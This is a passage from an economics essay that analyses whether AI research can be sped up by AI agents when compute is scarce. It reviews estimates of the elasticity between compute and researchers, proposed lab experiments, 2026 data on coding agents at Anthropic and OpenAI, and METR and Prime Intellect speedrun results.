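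This calculation is very rough because it combines industry-wide costs with headcounts at two companies over two years. If wages rose, or if the number of near-frontier experiments fell, σ would be higher. But it suggests that even someone who thinks research needs large experiments should not assume σ is close to zero. The range from 0.55 to 0.9 includes the estimate for manufacturing, and its upper end is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

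### Wages, staff and the choices firms make

The wage data may be least accurate for recent years. AI companies pay their staff much of their compensation in shares, which have become far more valuable since 2017, but Whitfill and Wu assume that salary stayed at 40% of total pay. If total pay rose faster than salaries, researchers became more expensive relative to compute than the data show. Laboratories would then have shifted to compute in response to a larger price change, and the raw-compute estimate would be too high.

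The headcounts could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. They combine researchers and engineers with other staff, which does not bias the estimate if the proportions stayed the same. But if OpenAI hired mostly sales and product staff after it released ChatGPT in 2022, its research staff grew more slowly than its headcount. Compute per researcher then rose faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate would be too low.

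The elasticity is also hard to estimate because laboratories choose how much compute and labour to use, and help to set the wages of the few researchers they compete for. If researchers found a way to use large clusters much more effectively, each researcher would become more valuable and wages would rise. Laboratories would also buy more compute per researcher. A regression would attribute the extra compute to the higher wages, even if laboratories weren't substituting compute for researchers.

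To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu use an instrumental variable, one that affects the relative price of the inputs but should not otherwise affect the choice between them. Their instrument is the level of skilled wages near each laboratory, which influences what the laboratory has to pay. Using it raises the raw-compute estimate slightly, to 2.77, and moves the near-frontier estimate to 0.13, which is at least a possible value. But in the near-frontier regression the instrument predicts relative prices only weakly, by the usual statistical test.

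The instrument also leaves the largest problem, which is that nearly everything in the data changed together over time. Local wages rose, chips became cheaper, models grew and researchers found better ways to use compute. The regressions allow for permanent differences between firms but not for changes that affected all firms in the same year. If γ rose as researchers changed their methods, the raw-compute regression attributes the resulting compute purchases to substitution and so overestimates σ.

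Whitfill and Wu list this common growth, the small number of firms and the unreliable data among the reasons to treat their results with caution. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive".

### What critics of the estimates proposed

Readers of the online version also questioned whether laboratories minimise costs as the method requires. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. On those guesses, an extra 1% of labour raises output about 2.5 times as much as an extra 1% of compute, so a cost-minimising company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought Anthropic's actual ratio was only about 0.28. This roughly ninefold mismatch suggested that some assumption of the method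 was false, rather than that σ was as extreme as 2.58 or −0.10.

Whitfill and Wu replied that the best figures they had were for OpenAI, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. If the reader's guesses also held for OpenAI, this would reduce the mismatch to between three- and fourfold. But they accepted the general point. A company that grows very fast also pays for recruiting, training and managing new staff, so an extra researcher costs more than the wage. A large buyer of chips may get a discount, and a company may receive compute through an investment deal at a non-market price. If these costs changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu suggested controlling for the size of each firm's staff in earlier years.

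Companies may also buy chips for reasons other than current research, such as serving more customers or saving compute for when AI systems can do the research. Either reason would make laboratories look more willing to replace labour with compute than they are.

Another objection was that the data cover only the number of researchers, not their speed or ability. Forethought had raised the same objection to estimates from other industries. A company can buy little extra speed or ability on the labour market, so its purchases do not show whether these could make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had treated all labour as the same and that σ might not stay constant as inputs grow. If σ starts above 1 and later falls below 1, AI progress could accelerate explosively for a while and then fizzle out.

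The objection that most changed Whitfill and Wu's estimate was that better algorithms let a laboratory learn more from each chip-hour, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental prices did. They accepted this for the raw-compute model, assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's appendix gives the same figure for its version with adjusted compute prices. At that value compute and labour are weak complements rather than easy substitutes, though the estimate is only about one standard error below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. With a compute weight of two thirds, a thousand times the labour would give about six times the research at a σ of 0.89, compared with 170 times at a σ of 2.58.

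However, the adjustment they described in their reply seems incomplete. Better algorithms also increase the effective quantity of compute, so algorithmic efficiency, A, belongs on both sides of the equation:

ln(AK/L) = σ × ln(Aw/p) + constant

The equation in their reply includes A only in the price. Including A on both sides moves the estimate closer to 1 but leaves it above 1, because laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on an input whose effective price was falling. If all the variables followed smooth trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 together imply a corrected value of roughly 1.5. The adjustment therefore weakens the evidence for easy substitution but does not provide evidence for complementarity.

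### An earlier estimate of compute's weight

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson had already estimated a production function for deep learning in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). Using data from two relatively mature computer vision applications, they found that ideas in deep learning depend notably more on computational capital than ideas in US research and development as a whole.

Their result concerns the weight of compute, γ, not the elasticity, σ. A high weight is compatible with compute and labour being either substitutes or complements, but it reduces what extra labour can add to a fixed stock of chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, for example, the gain from a thousandfold increase in the workforce falls from 10 times to 5.6 times when γ rises from two thirds to three quarters.

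Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson drew an optimistic conclusion because they considered an economy where capital can grow. If other sciences adopt deep learning and become more capital-intensive, each scientist will work with more computing power, and in their model this permanently raises the rate at which ideas accumulate. But a laboratory that cannot get more chips cannot increase the input that matters more. The estimate also predates the large language models that laboratories now build, so recent spending shares are a better guide to these laboratories' γ.

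### Experiments that could settle the question

Historical data cannot separate the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that changed. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning different compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. With random assignment, a team's resources would no longer depend on how promising its managers think its work is.

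Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could use AI labour in place of human labour, since starting a hundred extra agents is far easier than hiring a hundred people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The table gives a team's predicted research output, as a multiple of its current output, for different values of σ. The predictions assume a compute weight of two thirds, constant returns and no duplicated effort.

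| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice of both | 100 times the researchers | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 2 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

In principle, the managers' three answers are enough to tell complements from substitutes. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to equal the gain from doubling both, as in 1.26 × 1.59 = 2. The inputs are complements if the product of the separate gains is less than the joint gain, because each input is then worth more when the other is plentiful, and substitutes if the product is greater. This comparison still works if some of the effort is duplicated, because duplication reduces all three gains consistently.

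Managers' guesses would have to be very precise, because the two separate gains multiply to 2.13 if σ is 2.58 and to 1.91 if σ is 0.7. Nobody can predict research output to within a few per cent. The survey could detect near-perfect complementarity, for which the product would be 1, but it could not settle the disagreement between Forethought and Epoch AI, who mostly argue about values between 0.7 and 1.

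Larger changes would distinguish these values much better. With a hundred times the labour, output is more than twice as high under Cobb-Douglas as at the manufacturing value of σ. An experiment with AI agents could produce a change of this size. If the saturation view is right, output would soon level off as a team added agents, instead of continuing to rise as the opposing view predicts. But a flat result could also mean that the agents were poor researchers or duplicated one another's work. Agents also need chips to run on, so the laboratory would have to supply their inference compute separately from the compute for experiments.

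Cutting compute is another way to create a large change. Under constant returns, a team with a tenth of its usual compute produces a tenth of what it would produce with its usual compute and ten times the staff. A laboratory can therefore learn, without hiring anyone, what a much larger workforce would achieve. Cutting compute by 90% should reduce output by 83% if σ is 0.7, but by only 68% if σ is 2.58.

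Neither kind of experiment shows by itself whether research needs near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A team with plenty of compute but no access to large runs should produce many ideas that later fail if small runs are a poor guide. If they are a good guide, total compute should matter much more than the size of the largest run. Cunningham and colleagues identify this uncertainty about whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute as a weakness of the existing estimates, along with poor data.

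Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to resolve everything. Testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Teams at the same company also share ideas, so a team with little compute may benefit from what a team with more compute discovers. An experiment lasting a few months would measure only the short-run σ, which is probably lower than the long-run σ.

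When Whitfill and Wu published their estimates in 2025, they planned to run randomised trials. No laboratory appears to have published the results of such a trial since, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside laboratories as future work in September 2026. Forethought's interviews with five researchers come close to the proposed survey, but Forethought asked about changing the speed and number of researchers together, not about extra compute alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six people about compute alone, and the respondents expected to work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. That is nearly twice the highest figure in the table, probably because the respondents were AI safety researchers whose work needs little compute. Nobody has published answers to the same question from managers of the teams that develop the largest models.

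## What AI research agents have changed by 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over much of the programming at AI laboratories and began to run experiments, which gave the laboratories a great deal more research labour without hiring. This is the closest any laboratory has come to multiplying its workforce without adding chips, but it only partly tests the saturation view because the laboratories bought many more chips over the same period. The evidence is also limited because most of the figures come from companies that sell the agents.

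### How much labour the agents add

Anthropic says that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also reports that its engineers each add about eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. By a broader measure that Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the measure.

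An increase in code produces a smaller increase in research. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's reasoning is easiest to see if coding used to take a third of a researcher's time and code combines with the rest of the work in a Cobb-Douglas function. Eight times the code then doubles the researcher's output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. The gain is smaller if agents write longer code to do the same job.

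Staff surveys give figures in a similar range. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity when the company tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

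Claude leads 26% of the research, which suggests a smaller gain. If that share took no staff time, people could spend all their time on the other 74%, and the company would do about 1.35 times as much work. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with the rest. The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from a modest increase in research labour to a fourfold one, far below the thousandfold increase in the thought experiments.

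### Agents and experiments on the same chips

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The number of tokens (units of text) that agents processed inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress.

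OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but it grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, experiments would have 10% less compute. Under Cobb-Douglas with a compute weight of two thirds, the agents would have to raise effective labour by 23% to make up for the loss. If they used 30% of the compute, they would have to double effective labour.

The same function implies a limit on how far this should go. If agents did all the thinking, a laboratory would get the most research by giving them a third of its research chips, because labour's weight in the function is one third, and keeping the other two thirds for experiments.

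Agents can also help labs get more output from the chips they have. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation, autonomously completed several of the improvements that made GPT-5.6 cheaper to run. The company's engineers and agents worked on caching, the low-level code that controls the chips, and other ways to use the hardware more efficiently. Any chips this frees can be used for experiments, though OpenAI does not say how much of the saving came from the model's own work.

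### The pace of progress

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Anthropic likewise reports no sustained twofold acceleration that it can attribute to AI.

On almost any view, the increase in labour was too small to produce a doubling, so this does not confirm the sceptic's view that extra labour achieves little. The table shows the expected effect of more labour on research effort if compute has a weight of two thirds. The figures in brackets are the resulting growth of the index, in points a year, if software accounts for half of the original 14 points and the speed of software progress rises in proportion to research effort.

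| Effective labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.23 (16) | 1.26 (16) | 1.30 (16) |
| × 4 | 1.46 (17) | 1.59 (18) | 1.83 (20) |
| × 20 | 1.90 (20) | 2.71 (26) | 5.23 (44) |

Even if the fourfold claim were true of every researcher, the index would rise by only 17 to 20 points a year, whether labour and compute are complements or easy substitutes. Doubling the index's growth would require software progress to triple. That would take 27 times the labour under Cobb-Douglas, and no amount of labour would be enough at the manufacturing value of σ.

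One year of index scores is not enough to distinguish growth of 16 points a year from 18, because each new model moves the best score by several points at once. The scores would become informative only if agents raised effective labour about 20-fold and kept it there. If growth then stayed near 16 points a year, that would be evidence against both Cobb-Douglas and easy substitution.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

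Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining progress at a 15% gain in research productivity per index point. They derive it from the condition that the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, r; the percentage gain in research effort from one more index point; and the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises.

They take the return to research to be 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. For the third quantity, they use the relation between models' training compute and their scores, which implies that the index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

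At that threshold, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%. With a return of 1, the extra effort improves algorithms by another 1%, so each gain produces another of the same size. Below the threshold, each round adds less than the one before.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of this period and had quadrupled it by the end. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

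The fourfold figure comes from staff who used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the comparison mixes models. It also describes the productivity of people, not of research as a whole, and correcting for this makes a large difference. Under Cobb-Douglas, the table gives a 1.59-fold gain in research effort for four times the labour, which is only about 3% a point when spread over 16 points.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The slowest estimate of algorithmic progress implies a return of 0.4 and a threshold of 38%. The fastest implies a return of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, in which case a true gain of 9% would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on scale also weakens the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise the index equally. If algorithms add less capability when training runs stop growing, the threshold on fixed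 hardware is higher than 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show such a trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain over those points would be about 19% a point before any correction for compute. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

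### What more spending on agents buys

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure what happens when a laboratory keeps adding agents, which surveys cannot show. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

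METR compared agents with people using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually make faster progress at first and then fall behind, so people are the better use of money beyond that budget.

To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record. The results suggested that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found that surprising, because it would have expected people to use up the easier ideas first.

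METR then ran six AI models as autonomous agents, starting from the record of March 2026. Each had five days, up to $10,000 to spend and constant access to 32 H100s. The raw results overstated progress because training times vary from run to run, so METR repeated the measurements many times. These showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress. The best two models made as much progress as one or two typical human contributions.

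| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that survived re-testing | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Expenditure horizon | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 for each 1% | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 for each 1% | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The returns to spending diminished quickly. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $2,500 to $5,000. The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had minimal effect on the contest, but it did not test people and agents working together.

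Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but evidence from the human contestants suggests that compute was not the bottleneck. One of the two whom METR interviewed said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of their records. That is about $300 a record, whereas an agent that spent $10,000 used $7,000 to $9,000 of compute to achieve a similar improvement.

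People with good ideas therefore needed a small fraction of the compute the agents used. This supports the argument that better research judgement can replace experiments, and shows how little of that judgement the agents had. Part of the difference comes from METR's set-up, since agents with 32 chips always available had little reason to use less compute. METR expects a better set-up to lower the cost but not to greatly increase the largest speed-up the agents could find.

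The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the best two models good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs." GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. Its best idea was a faster way to load training data, which it found by examining how long each step took.

### A limit set by what agents can find

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents pick faster but reach only the lowest ones. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

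λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so agents alone cannot reduce the share of apples left on the tree below 1 − λ.

Suppose agents can reach a fifth of the apples and pick ten times as fast per dollar as people. A laboratory should start with agents and switch to people when people would pick more with the next dollar. That happens once the agents have picked 56% of the apples they can reach, or 11% of all apples. If the laboratory used only agents, it would get at most 20% of the apples, however much it spent. This is why one agent can be as good as one person for a while even though two agents are not as good as two people.

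In the standard models, more capable AI speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty instead expect each new generation of AI models to cause a single jump in progress, after which research returns to the human pace. Laboratories release models so often that these jumps may look like smooth growth. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents can achieve the equivalent of about a week of professional work, though another passage puts it at about a month. METR's largest horizon is $3,300, which would pay for only 22 hours of human work.

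Returns diminish in Cunningham and Shetty's model even though it leaves out compute for experiments, whose scarcity they mention only as a possible further bottleneck. A better AI model raises the ceiling, even if the laboratory buys no hardware, because it can make improvements that the previous one could not. Progress could then become self-sustaining if each generation of agents improved the next by more than it had itself been improved. That also depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' reach. Similarly, Tadepalli's model requires AI to take over new tasks, not just do the old ones more cheaply.

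Newer agents seem to get further. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 18 models on another version of the speedrun, in runs of up to about eight days on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap the company used to measure progress, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models used the same kind of hardware, but their runs differed in length.

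Fable 5 still had diminishing returns. The contest's starting score is about 3,290, judging by the published percentages, and lower is better. Fable 5 reached 3,010 in its first day, then took about another week to make a similar gain and finish at 2,726. Prime Intellect also cautions that methods from such a contest may not work in training real models.

### Why progress has not sped up more

On the saturation view, so much extra labour has had so little visible effect because compute is scarce. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) describes when the ability to test ideas would be the limit. If ideas succeed or fail at random, thinking about them doesn't help, and only the number of tests matters. But AI could save many tests if success follows a pattern that a good researcher can learn.

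The speedruns are evidence against randomness, since people and better models both got further than weaker agents without needing more compute. The slowdown in METR's runs cannot come mainly from scarce chips, because a single test took less than two minutes and the agents had more chips than they used well. But this result applies only to cheap tests. A single test of a new method in a laboratory's largest model may cost millions of dollars, and no public study has tested agents under those conditions.

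The speedruns fit better with the explanation that agents are not yet good substitutes for researchers. Only 4 of the 18 Anthropic staff who answered a question about Mythos Preview thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI can already automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but is unsure how much of research it can do. Clark reports that Mythos Preview made a small model's training code run 52 times as fast, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But when agents had to improve a finished model by training it further, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

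Agents' weakness in judgement may not last. In comparisons at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. If agents catch up in judgement as well as programming, compute could become the main limit on research for the first time, and evidence from 2026 would be of little use in estimating how tight that limit is.

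The effect may also be real but not yet visible in the index. An improvement that an agent finds reaches the index only after a laboratory trains and releases a model that uses it. Much of OpenAI's 100-fold increase is so recent that models released by September 2026 may contain little of the resulting research. Even without this delay, the effect would be hard to see at first. If agents raised research effort by 59%, as fourfold labour would under Cobb-Douglas, the index would be only about two points higher after six months.

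If this last explanation is right and agents' work is only slow to appear, the index should rise noticeably faster in 2027, as models developed with today's agents come out. If it keeps rising by about 15 points a year while agents take over more of the work, the delay will no longer be a good explanation.

To find out whether scarce compute or weak agents limit research more, a laboratory would have to change one at a time. It could give the same agents twice the experimental compute, and then give better agents the original amount. Only the extra compute should help much if compute is the limit, while better agents should make most of the difference if ability is the limit, as they did in the speedruns. The test would have to use experiments close in size to those that laboratories rely on. It could be included in the randomised trials that economists have proposed.

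Once agents do most of the research, a laboratory's division of chips would also be evidence of whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. The CES function implies that the best ratio of chips for agents to chips for experiments is proportional to a^(σ−1), where a is the amount of research labour that an agent produces per chip. As agents improve, a laboratory should move chips from agents to experiments if labour and compute are complements, and from experiments to agents if they are substitutes. The recent growth at OpenAI does not yet show which is true, because agents are still replacing people, which raises the agents' share of chips whatever the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for research.
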